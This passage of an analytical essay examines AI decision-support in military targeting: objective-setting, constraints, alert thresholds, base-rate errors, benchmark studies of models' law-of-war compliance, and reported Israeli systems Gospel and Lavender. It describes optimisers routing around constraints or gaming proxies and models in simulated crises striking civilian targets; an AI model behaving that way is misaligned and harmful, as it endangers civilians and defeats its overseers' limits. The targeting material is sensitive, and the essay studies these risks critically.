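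Armed forces already handle nested objectives by having each commander restate a narrower objective, with its limits, for the level below. Decisions can be divided between people and software in the same way. At every level, a person states the objective, the software proposes ways to achieve it, and a person has to adopt one of them before it becomes the objective for the next level. Software could compare pumping stations once a commander had decided to attack the fuel supply, but it could not go from "make them withdraw" to a pumping station without a person first choosing the fuel supply.

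This gives the division a fixed meaning at each level and, in principle, answers Roff's point about command. In practice, it depends on people at the lower levels actually making choices. When staff do everything on one screen, as they can in Maven, they lose some of the handovers at which they would have restated the objective. The sceptical artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept" was formally adopting objectives, but there is little sign that he judged them.

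### Forbidden means

Suppose the software measures success in securing the city by the number of attacks on troops. It calculates that cutting off the water would reduce attacks most, because most residents would leave and the fighters could no longer hide among them. The means-ends reasoning is good, but the plan would use thirst to drive people from their homes. Weber's value-rational soldier would refuse to carry it out, and a planner who assumes that only the goal raises moral questions would have no reason to expect that refusal.

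The usual reply is to impose side-constraints, which limit what one may do in pursuit of any goal. Staff remove the forbidden actions before the software scores the rest, as the cap on expected deaths removed option A in the brigade example. A heavy penalty for cutting off the water would be weaker protection, because a large enough predicted gain could still outweigh it.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gives a reason to settle such limits in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes his idea of an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, Ann has to make an important investment decision after a long, stressful day. She has reason not to trust her assessment of the merits, however convincing it seems, because she is likely to get it wrong. In Raz's account, an exclusionary reason prevails over the reasons it excludes,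 however strong they are. A staff officer who has been awake for twenty hours has a similar reason not to reconsider whether cutting off the water might be justified this once.

Some constraints also follow from stating the objective properly. The same encyclopedia article reports Richardson's view that the end someone acts for partly indicates what they will not do. For example, a commander who wants to secure the city for its residents has already ruled out making them leave.

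Constraints for software are hard to write because the tool will search for the best remaining plan, which may resemble the forbidden one. If staff prohibit attacks on the waterworks, the next highest-scoring plan may be to destroy the power station that runs its pumps. The software can rank that plan highly simply because its model predicts fewer attacks once residents leave.

Some constraints concern the part a harm plays in a plan. Many moral traditions distinguish harm intended as a means from harm foreseen as a side effect. For example, one plan might cut a water main to drive residents out of a city, while another might break the same main in destroying an ammunition store beneath the street. Both may leave the same number of people without water, so a formula that scores only outcomes might not distinguish them. A reviewer can ask whether each plan would still work if the residents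 kept their water. The attack on the store would succeed, but the plan to empty the city would fail because it depends on the harm. Software could help with this check by rerunning its prediction without the harm.

No list of constraints is likely to be complete. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* argues that nobody can fully state how moral properties depend on nonmoral ones. If so, no set of measurable features, such as distance from a school or markings on a roof, could identify every wrongful attack. Fixed constraints would still rule out the clear cases, but a person would have to examine the plans that pass, with the authority to reject one for a reason nobody had written down.

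### Value choices in technical settings

The remaining objection is that the software's settings, the part of the work that looks most like engineering, can decide questions of value that nobody raised with the commander. This can happen even when the commander has specified the objective, restated it at each level and prohibited certain means.

Software needs something it can measure, so engineers give it a proxy for the objective. The number of attacks per week is an obvious proxy for security in a city, but a force can reduce that number by stopping its patrols, which leaves attackers with fewer targets. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, which gave units an incentive to count dead civilians as enemies. Better software would not solve this, because a more capable optimiser is also better at finding ways to improve its score without achieving the objective.

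A system can also learn a proxy during training that no one chose. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French describes an experiment in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues trained an image classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. They deliberately chose pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers wanted to know whether graduate students who had taken a machine learning course would notice. In French's view, too many of them trusted the classifier until they learned what it was using. A system that flags enemy vehicles could similarly rely on the district where they are parked, which would put everyone living there at greater risk.

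The set of options matters as much as the measure. If engineers connect a planning tool only to a database of aircraft and bombs, it will never propose buying up satellite bandwidth to keep pictures from an enemy, an example the US Air Force itself gives. French quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who argues that choosing which data to use or leave out is a moral choice. If a tool's records include destroyed vehicles but no displaced families, displacement will not count against any plan it produces.

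The order in which software lists targets can decide which ones are attacked. Suppose it nominates 1,000 targets and the force has aircraft for 300. Sorting by time to strike favours targets near an airbase, and sorting by military value favours headquarters, which may be in towns. Sorting by lowest expected civilian harm would put isolated depots first. All three lists can contain the same targets and correct predictions, but if officers start at the top and stop when the aircraft run out, each list leads to a different campaign.

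Even the instruction to choose the plan with the highest expected value implies an attitude to risk. The encyclopedia's article on practical reason notes that some people give more weight to avoiding the worst outcomes than this rule does, and that others settle for an option that is good enough. A general who prefers a modest, reliable gain to a gamble with a higher expected value is not necessarily making a mistake.

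### The alert threshold

A threshold is the score above which software flags a possible target or recommends an attack. The choice of threshold follows from a judgement about whether a false alarm or a missed target is worse, although it looks like a technical setting.

Let $p$ be the probability that the target is lawful. If the force attacks and the target turns out to be unlawful, the cost is $C$. If it holds fire and the target was lawful, the cost is $B$, for example because a rocket launcher survives and fires. Correct decisions cost nothing for now. The expected cost of attacking is then $(1-p)C$, and the expected cost of holding fire is $pB$. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

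$$(1-p)\,C < p\,B$$

Adding $pC$ to both sides gives $C < p(B+C)$, so the force should attack only when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If wrongly attacking and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly attacking is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 0.95.

Suppose the software gives 40 of 100 candidates a 0.97 probability of being lawful targets, 30 a probability of 0.92 and the other 30 a probability of 0.6. Suppose also that all of these probabilities are accurate.

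| $C$ compared with $B$ | Threshold | Candidates recommended | Unlawful targets among them (expected) | Lawful targets left off (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 100 | about 16 | 0 |
| 9 times | 0.9 | 70 | about 4 | 18 |
| 19 times | 0.95 | 40 | about 1 | about 46 |

An engineer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 because it is the default has decided that killing a family in a truck is no worse than letting a launcher escape. Probably neither the engineer nor the officer who receives the list knows this.

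The formula weighs only the harm from errors, so clearing the threshold does not make an attack lawful. An attack on a target that is certainly lawful can still be disproportionate because of the people nearby. If harm to bystanders is given weight $K$ whether or not the target is lawful, the threshold rises to $(C+K)/(B+C)$. If $K$ is greater than $B$, the threshold exceeds 1 and no degree of certainty is enough. The formula also omits the option of looking again, which the duty of precautions often requires. If an officer says that missing the launcher would be four times as bad as a wrongful attack, the threshold falls to 0.2. An attack could then clear the threshold even when the target is probably civilian, which the rule of distinction plainly forbids.

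A single value of $C$ also treats all wrongful attacks alike. French argues that people should care about the kinds of error a system makes as well as how many. For example, she thinks it would be unethical to use medical software that makes fewer mistakes overall than human medics but consistently underestimates the survival chances of one race or gender. A targeting tool with a low overall error rate might make most of its mistakes in one neighbourhood, and the table above would not show this.

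French also retells the story of Michael Campbell, a colonel in the US Marines, who commanded a tank unit in Somalia in 1992. He had orders to destroy three enemy tanks at the edge of a poor civilian community. As his unit came within range, the tanks' turrets turned towards it, and his subordinates urged him to fire first. He refused. The hatches then opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them. If the tanks had been manned, his refusal might have led to the deaths of his own marines. If someone had set a threshold for firing beforehand with an ordinary tank battle in mind, this situation would probably have met it.

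Defenders of the division can answer that a tool's makers can disclose its hidden value choices. Before anyone uses the tool, they can tell a commander what it measures as success, which options it leaves out, how it sorts the list and which mistakes its thresholds weigh more heavily. The commander then approves or changes these settings for the operation. For thresholds, a table like the one above would be more useful than the number 0.9, because it shows the threshold's effects. The commander could also require a higher threshold near schools, or a different one for vehicles than for buildings.

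This is a good answer where somebody can state the setting. It is weaker for values that a model has absorbed from its training data, as the wolf classifier learned to rely on snow, because its makers cannot disclose what they have not found. Testing can expose some of these values, for instance by checking whether a vehicle's score changes when only its district is changed. Approval also has to lapse when the circumstances change, because a commander who accepted a threshold for an armoured battle in open desert has not approved it for fighting in a city.

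### The disagreement test

These replies save a limited form of premise 2. People can separate means from objectives, but they have to do it for each objective, at each level and in each piece of software. They also need a way to recognise when an output contains a judgement about objectives.

They can ask whether reasonable people who agree on the facts, including the predictions and their uncertainty, would still disagree about this output. If they would not, the output is a matter of means-ends reasoning, and software may settle it if it is good enough at the task. If they would, the output contains a judgement about objectives, and under the division a person has to make that judgement.

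| Output | What people could still dispute | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft's flight time to a depot | Nothing | Nothing |
| A 92 per cent probability that a building is a command post | How much certainty an attack requires | The threshold |
| A list of 50 targets in order of "priority" | Whether speed, military value or civilian safety should come first | The basis for the order |
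| A report that the city is 80 per cent "secure" | What a secure city is | The meaning of the objective |
| A single recommended course of action | Which losses are worth which gains | The choice between plans |

A staff can run the test with fairly little effort by giving several officers the same predictions, asking each separately what they would recommend, and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, someone asks why. The disagreement is about facts if an officer thinks the bridge is stronger than the software predicts, and about values if the officer accepts the prediction but would not cut off the hospital on the far side.

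Some targeting terms, such as "threat", "high-value" and "hostile", describe and evaluate at the same time, so an evaluation can be mistaken for a description. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts. Two officers may agree about everything a man has done and still disagree about whether he is a threat, so software that labels him one is making an evaluation as well as reporting what it detected. It should instead report the behaviour, such as digging beside a road at night, and leave the label to a person.

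A disagreement should matter to the test only if it would change what the force does. Otherwise the test would send almost everything back to a person, since people can disagree about how to round a number. In the example of the delayed brigade, one plan scored highest whenever the penalty for a civilian death was between 2 and 10 points. If every officer would set the penalty within that range, they can disagree about the exact figure and still choose the same plan. If one of them would set it at 15, the choice of plan depends on a moral question, and the software should show that dependence instead of a single recommendation.

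The test can also miss a value choice that everyone in the group shares. Officers who trained together may all rank a headquarters above a depot without noticing that they have made a value choice. The group should therefore include people likely to see the output differently, such as a military lawyer, an officer from an allied force, or somebody who has lived in the city.

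## Whether only people may make moral judgements in war

Premise 3 of the argument for the division is that only people may make judgements about objectives, including judgements about what harm is acceptable. Its defenders tend to run together three different claims:

- **Machines cannot judge well.** They get moral questions wrong too often.
- **Machines cannot judge for moral reasons.** Even when they reach the right answer, they do not grasp or care about what makes it right.
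- **Machines may not judge, even if they do it well.** Letting them do so wrongs the people at risk or damages the people in charge.

Better software could disprove the claim that machines judge badly, but would not by itself disprove the other two claims. Most of the arguments come from the debate about autonomous weapons, so they may not apply to decision-support systems, which only make recommendations.

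### Whether anyone can write moral rules down

Philosophers call morality codifiable if its rules can be stated so completely that applying them takes no further judgement. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that it is not, and that a machine that follows rules therefore cannot replace moral judgement. They find support in rival schools of ethics. John Stuart Mill, who judged actions by their consequences, thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. Followers of Kant, who start from principles, still need judgement to decide which principle applies to a case.

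The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives two military examples in *Robots and Respect*. In many parts of the world men carry rifles as a matter of honour, so a rifle doesn't show that someone is fighting. A gravely wounded soldier is not a lawful target, but a sensor may not be able to tell him from a soldier lying in ambush. People can often tell the difference from context and from what they expect others to do.

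The roboticist Ronald Arkin takes the opposite view. He proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would hold an armed robot to the laws of war. As Sparrow summarises his case, future robots may comply better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger, need not share human cognitive biases, and can take more risks to confirm a target before firing. Arkin relies partly on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which soldiers admitted to abuses and described others that nobody had reported. He thinks robots need only behave better than those soldiers, not perfectly.

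Sparrow rejects this standard, arguing that a unit that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse itself by pointing out that other units kill three. He thinks Arkin's case works only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters. He is right about excuses, but a government choosing between two ways of fighting also has to consider how many civilians each would kill. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some lethal robots by asking whether they distribute risk fairly, rather than by counting deaths. Sparrow accepts that machines might be reliable where there are few civilians, for instance against submarines or aircraft in a defined area.

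Arkin's argument applies only partly to decision-support systems. A robot can hold fire because it doesn't have to protect its own life, but the staff at a distant headquarters are seldom under fire anyway. They do get tired, angry and attached to their first guess. Software could help with that, although an angry officer can still ignore its recommendation.

The codifiability objection is also weaker than it was in 2015, because engineers did not build today's language models by programming moral rules into them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that models acquired at least some moral reasoning from training on internet text, and then on instructions and human feedback. If morality resists codification, that counts against a governor built from written rules, but researchers still have to test whether a trained model judges badly.

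### How well recent models judge

Zhu and Lazar report the most favourable result. They used moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written scoring guides listing what a good analysis should consider. Models did rather poorly when earlier researchers scored their free-form answers against these guides. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write their own guides, and those by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points.

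Unlike intelligence reports, moral dilemmas usually make the relevant facts obvious. Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, embedded morally relevant features among irrelevant details and found that several models were significantly worse than people at spotting them. Newer models may be more consistent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) made morally irrelevant changes to 1,000 cases and found that eight models still picked out much the same features. But a consistent model can still repeatedly overlook a morally relevant feature, such as the presence of a clinic.

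*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI models follow the law of war. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law 92 per cent of the time. The worst, Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied 31 per cent of the time, and only 7.5 per cent after the researchers compressed it to run faster. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, and the models seemed to break rules mainly because they did not identify that the rules applied. Three of the nine models also marked the answers, although they used checklists written by military law experts.

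Two models appear both in this test and in Zhu and Lazar's:

| Model | Philosophers' points covered | Compliance with the law of war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 31% |

The small model is nearly as good as the large one at listing moral considerations but far worse at proposing a lawful plan. The tests use different cases and scales, but the contrast suggests that listing moral considerations well is weak evidence of good judgement. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), some of the 13 models examined showed a similar gap, giving sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflected much cruder reasoning.

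Models also do better when the violation is obvious. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) found that most of the eight models it tested refused requests that explicitly broke the law of war. Staff officers, however, rarely ask for a war crime explicitly. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), three models each acted as governments in 30 simulated crises. Gemini 2.5 attacked at least one purely civilian target in about a sixth of its crises, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in two-thirds. These models are now old, and half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression. The average civilian toll of the strikes also rose as the crises went on, so testing a model on single questions could miss the problem.

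Models can apply the law more consistently than judges, but also more rigidly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges were swayed by sympathy but not by precedent. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggests that applying rules without mistake may be a weakness, because law students also apply the law rigidly and few people would want them as judges. Rigidity is mostly useful in applying a rule against attacking hospitals, but less so in deciding whether civilian harm would be "excessive", because no rule settles that.

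A model that often reaches the right verdict may still reason badly about the law. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested a model in three set-ups on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In two set-ups its accuracy was 77 per cent, the same as if it had answered "violation" every time, and in the third it got one more case right. Yet the quality of its reasoning differed markedly between set-ups. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored the reasoning itself, and the models' overall results ranged from 0.34 to 0.58 out of 1.

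No score here would justify leaving judgements about civilian harm to a model, though it is too sweeping to say that machines cannot judge well. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, but their own safety checks won't show whether those models have closed the gap. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that the checks used to decide whether a model is safe to sell leave out international law and military decision support. Poor judgement also matters in a tool that only makes recommendations, because a person may accept its advice.

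### Acting for the right reasons

Researchers who test models increasingly distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the risk of a "facsimile", a model that imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments. A facsimile might fail in an unfamiliar case, so the worry is partly about reliability. Purves and colleagues go further and object to a machine deciding whom to kill even if its decisions are as good as the best soldier's.

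Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is a combatant who threatens others.
2. To act for a reason, one must take some consideration to count in favour of the act, which requires something like a belief.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. Therefore there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill.

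They support the opening step with two imagined soldiers. One is a sociopath who obeys every rule of war but gives no weight to moral considerations. The other is a racist who kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred. Many people would be uneasy about sending either to war, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting thousands like them. Just war theory has also traditionally required a right intention.

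One reply is that an artillery shell has no reasons either. People accept this because the gunner has reasons, and an officer who launches an autonomous weapon may have them too. Purves and colleagues answer that a "smart" mine would choose whom to kill, whereas an ordinary landmine does not. They concede that a mine able to spare civilians would be better in that respect, and that their objection can be outweighed if machines do significantly better than soldiers, so it counts against such weapons without ruling them out. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, thinks the argument is unsound.

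Whether the objection to machines making moral judgements applies to a decision-support system depends on what the system reports. If it reports a tank in an orchard and the officer attacks because of the tank, the officer is acting for the same reason as if a scout had reported it. But if the system reports only that a strike would be "proportionate", and the officer approves because the software is usually right, the officer has a reason to trust the software, but neither the officer nor anyone else has a view about why these particular deaths are acceptable.

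A model's written reasons can help an officer assess its recommendation, even if they don't reflect how the model reached it, because the officer can still recognise whether they are good reasons. But the officer also has to check for omissions, since a well-written case for a strike may leave out a clinic next to the target.

### Respect for the people targeted

Sparrow's own objection would hold even if machines made no mistakes. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be aimed at the other "as a subject". On this view, applying the rule of distinction involves recognising someone as a person who might have a right not to be attacked, and judging that he has lost it by fighting. If a machine chooses the target, nobody seems to have done this.

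Sparrow sees the difficulty with his argument. Unless the machine is a moral agent, it is a tool, and the relationship Nagel cares about holds between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. A missile officer who fires at distant coordinates doesn't know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If respect is possible in those cases, it is hard to see why it would be impossible with an autonomous weapon.

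Sparrow therefore turns to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead man doesn't suffer, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared understandings. Surveys have found strong public hostility to robots that kill, so Sparrow concludes that using them expresses disrespect and that states would be justified in banning them. He admits that this is a weaker case than critics would like. Most of the objection would disappear if the public came to accept such weapons.

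Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who cannot pass that permission on to a machine. This would explain why an attack by a machine wrongs soldiers, but it doesn't cover civilians, who never gave up the right.

The people at risk may care more about accuracy than about who made the judgement. Sparrow discusses the historian Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that this "consent" is coerced, because the civilians could only choose which danger to face. Sparrow is right that their preference does not justify an attack. But if a lawful attack will happen either way, a family living beside an ammunition depot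 has a strong claim to the method less likely to hit their house.

These arguments don't rule out a tool that only makes recommendations, as long as a person actually considers who would die. If an officer accepts whatever appears on the screen, as the artillery targeter who used Maven found himself doing, nobody has considered the people targeted, and the objection applies in full.

### Systematised killing

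In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz challenge Arkin's assumption that soldiers behave badly because of emotion. They accept that rage, fear and hatred have driven many atrocities. But some of the worst violence in history was cold and orderly. During the Second Boer War, for example, British forces swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. A machine without anger would not have prevented these drives and might have made them more efficient.

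Renic and Schwarz argue that highly systematised killing harms both sides. It sorts people into broad categories that hide individual differences, including those that would show someone should not be attacked. It also weakens the moral agency of the people doing the killing, who come to see it as authorised routine. They write about autonomous weapons, but much of this applies at least as well to decision-support systems, which classify and rank people and places long before anyone fires. Having a person approve each proposed target is a weak protection if approving is itself part of the routine.

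Renic and Schwarz's historical comparison has limits, because Kitchener, the British commander, already had the cruel aim of clearing civilians from the country. The same methods might not lead to the same result under a commander with different aims. They also acknowledge that the rules of war are a standardised system that restrains violence. How a tool uses information about individuals matters more than whether it is standardised. Showing an analyst that a suspected fighter left his militia in March makes him easier to see as an individual, while reducing him to a score of 87 makes that harder.

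### Loss of moral skill

Aristotle thought people become just by doing just things. Some virtue ethicists, who judge conduct by the character it expresses and forms, worry that officers will lose moral skill if machines make their judgements for them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. An officer who has spent ten years approving a machine's estimates of acceptable harm may have little practice to draw on when the network fails. Colonel Campbell had only his own judgement to rely on when he held his fire in Somalia.

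Unlike the argument from respect, this one applies even when the software only recommends and a person makes every final decision, because people build moral skill by weighing the considerations themselves. Armed forces could reduce the loss of skill by having officers record their own judgement before they see the software's, or by holding regular exercises without it. Arkin's survey suggests that soldiers' moral skill is often already poor, so there may be less to lose than the argument assumes. But somebody has to notice when the software's judgements are bad, and people are unlikely to notice if they have stopped making such judgements themselves.

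### When the system is more accurate than the commander

Suppose an armed force tests a system and a commander on 1,000 civilian buildings, and the system wrongly classifies 20 as military while the commander wrongly classifies 50. The claim that machines judge badly is then no longer a good objection to using the system for this task. The system may still lack moral reasons, but Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough improvement could outweigh this. A commander who understands the case can also supply those reasons.

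A system's judgement of whether civilian harm is excessive cannot be checked in the same way as its identification of a target. Investigators can find out after a strike whether a building was a barracks, but inspecting the site will not show how many civilian deaths destroying it would justify. Testers could only compare the system's answers with those of people, such as a panel of commanders and military lawyers. A high score would show that the system predicts the panel's answers well, but human judgement would still be the standard.

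Only the claim that machines may not judge even if they do it well therefore survives, and it supports only the narrow rule that a person must make the decision to kill. Greater accuracy does not meet Sparrow's demand that somebody consider the people targeted, but it does limit how a commander may use the authority to decide. In the test, overriding the system at every disagreement would lead to 50 wrongful attacks, and always following it would lead to 20. If the person and the system make the same mistake about only 10 buildings, attacking only when both independently classify a building as military would reduce the total to 10, though the force would also miss some lawful targets.

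The arguments from respect and systematised killing are objections to how people come to be killed, so they give little reason to stop software from blocking an attack. If the more accurate system classifies a building as civilian, a commander who still wants to attack it should need evidence the system did not have.

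## Identifying lawful targets

Targeting software tends to use a single label, such as "military facility", both to identify a building and to classify it as a lawful target. Whether the building is a barracks is a factual question that investigators can often settle by inspecting the ruins, but whether it is a lawful target is partly a legal judgement. How much judgement the label involves depends on the kind of target.

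### The legal tests

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that lawyers widely regard this definition as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

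A tank contributes to military action by its nature. A mountain pass may do so by its location, a half-built hangar by its purpose, meaning its intended future use, and a hotel by its current use, if officers run a headquarters from it. Use and purpose change, so a building can become a military objective and later stop being one. An attacker therefore needs to know the building's current use and purpose, and can't rely on a label that was correct ten years ago.

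The test for people is different. Attackers may target members of the enemy's armed forces at almost any time, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military, kill or injure protected people, or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to help one side at the other's expense.

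A man who plants a roadside bomb meets all three conditions, but a baker who sells him bread does not, because the sale is too many causal steps away from the explosion. The guidance also treats members of an armed group as lawful targets, even when they are asleep, if their continuing job is to fight, which excludes the group's accountant. The US government defines membership more broadly.

In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian, and that a school, a house or a place of worship is not in military use. The treaty does not quantify how much doubt triggers this presumption. Article 57 also requires attack planners to do everything feasible to verify the target. Just Security explains that what is feasible depends on the time and resources available, but argues that targeting data must at least be reasonably current. Under the American interpretation, a reasonable,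 good-faith belief satisfies the law, though what counts as reasonable is open to dispute.

The presumption depends on the duty to verify, because an attacker who never checks a building may have no doubts about it, and the presumption then doesn't protect the people inside.

### A tank, a power station and a person with a score

Identifying a tank as a lawful target is nearly all fact-finding. Once an officer knows that an object is a working enemy tank, few people would dispute that it is a military objective. Software has done some of this work for years. According to Airwars, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in February 2024 that computer vision had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria.

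Software can still get the facts wrong. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The Pentagon has probably replaced those models, but an older result from the US Air Force points to overconfidence as a more lasting problem. In 2021 a general reported that an experimental targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. An officer who set that system to report only targets with a score of at least 90 per cent could have received a list that was mostly wrong.

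Even when a tank has been correctly identified, there is some room for judgement about whether to attack it. The tanks that Colonel Campbell faced in Somalia were real, but their crews had abandoned them, so destroying them would have gained him little.

A power station leaves much more to judgement. Suppose it supplies an air-defence radar, a tank repair works and a city of 400,000 people. Engineers can calculate how much of the electricity goes to the army and how long the radar would be without power before its own generators took over. If the radar would be off for twenty minutes, somebody still has to decide whether that is a "definite" advantage. It may be a large advantage if aircraft are due to cross the border in that time, but it is none if nothing is planned. The same station can therefore be a lawful target one day and not the next, depending on what operations are planned.

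Governments also disagree about what counts as a contribution to military action. The United States includes objects that sustain a war economically, such as oil wells whose exports pay for weapons, while most other states require a closer connection to the fighting. Two lawyers could therefore accept all the engineers' figures and still disagree about whether the oil wells are a military objective. Software can supply such figures, but a person has to decide whether an object is a military objective, and then whether the harm to the city would be excessive.

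Scoring a person as a possible target can involve more judgement than classifying a power station, even if the score looks as simple as a label on a tank. Some systems rate how closely a person resembles known fighters, using features such as whom he calls, which chat groups he belongs to and how often he changes his phone. The legal test depends on what he does or what his job in an armed group is, and his associations are only indirect evidence of either. For example, a fighter's brother, his doctor and a journalist who interviewed him may all call him often.

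According to documents that the Intercept published in 2015, SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency, analysed phone records in Pakistan to find couriers for al-Qaeda. One of its highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The software correctly measured how closely his calls and journeys resembled a courier's, but his work included meeting militants, so the resemblance was not evidence that he was a courier.

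When engineers choose the training data, they can also decide a legal question without anyone noticing. Such a system learns from examples of people already labelled as fighters. If those examples include police officers or civil servants who work for an armed group's government, the system will look for more people like them, though a military lawyer might not count them as fighters. The system's score also has no time limit, whereas a civilian who takes part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so.

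### Why an accurate classifier can produce a bad list

Suppose that 20,000 of the 1,000,000 people in a territory are fighters, and that a classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These invented figures are favourable to the software.

The classifier flags 18,000 of the 20,000 fighters (90 per cent) and 9,800 of the 980,000 other people (1 per cent). The list therefore has 27,800 people on it, about 35 per cent of whom are not fighters.

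The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how probable something is given a piece of evidence:

$$P(\text{fighter} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ is the base rate (the share of the population who are fighters), $s$ is the share of fighters the classifier catches, and $f$ is the share of other people it wrongly flags. The numbers above give $0.018 / 0.0278$, or about 0.65.

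The classifier's maker could truthfully advertise it as 98.8 per cent accurate, since it classifies 988,200 of the million people correctly. But a program that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate, because only 2 per cent of the population are fighters. An officer deciding whether to trust a name on the list needs to know what share of the flagged people are fighters, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

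The share also changes when the same classifier is used somewhere else.

| Fighters per 1,000,000 people | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 180,000 | 8,000 | 96% |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |

An army could test the software in a camp full of fighters, get an excellent result, and then use it in a city where most of the people it flags are civilians. The error rates are the same throughout the table, but in practice they would probably change because people in a city have different habits from people in a camp.

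A flag in the middle row raises the chance that somebody is a fighter from 2 per cent to 65 per cent. That makes the person worth investigating further, and would save investigators a great deal of time. But the flag is a poor reason to attack, because a 35 per cent chance that the person is a civilian is doubt by any ordinary standard.

Further checks can make the list much more accurate if they use evidence the classifier did not have. Suppose analysts check every name this way, clear 90 per cent of the people wrongly flagged, and keep 95 per cent of the fighters. The list would then contain 17,100 fighters and 980 other people, so about 95 per cent of those on it would be fighters. At two hours a name, the checks would take 55,600 hours, or roughly 28 years of work for one person. A commander who wants the whole list checked this month would have to find several hundred analysts, attack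 fewer people or shorten the check.

### Gospel and Lavender

The first detailed public accounts of an army using such tools on a large scale date from 2023 and 2024 and concern Israel's war in Gaza. They describe Gospel, which recommended buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rated people.

In November 2023 the Israeli army's website described Gospel as a system that used AI to produce targets quickly, and said an analyst then compared them with his own assessment. Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. A former intelligence officer called the result a "mass assassination factory" in a November 2023 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine.

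Most of what is public about Lavender comes from an article Abraham published in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored almost everybody in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army had approved its wide use after officers checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

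The 90 per cent figure appears to be the share of marked people who really were linked to an armed group, so it corresponds to the 65 per cent in the invented example and is considerably better. If it held for all 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But a link to Hamas does not by itself satisfy the legal test, since Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries and police. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of the internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. The sample check might have missed such errors entirely if the checkers used the same loose definition.

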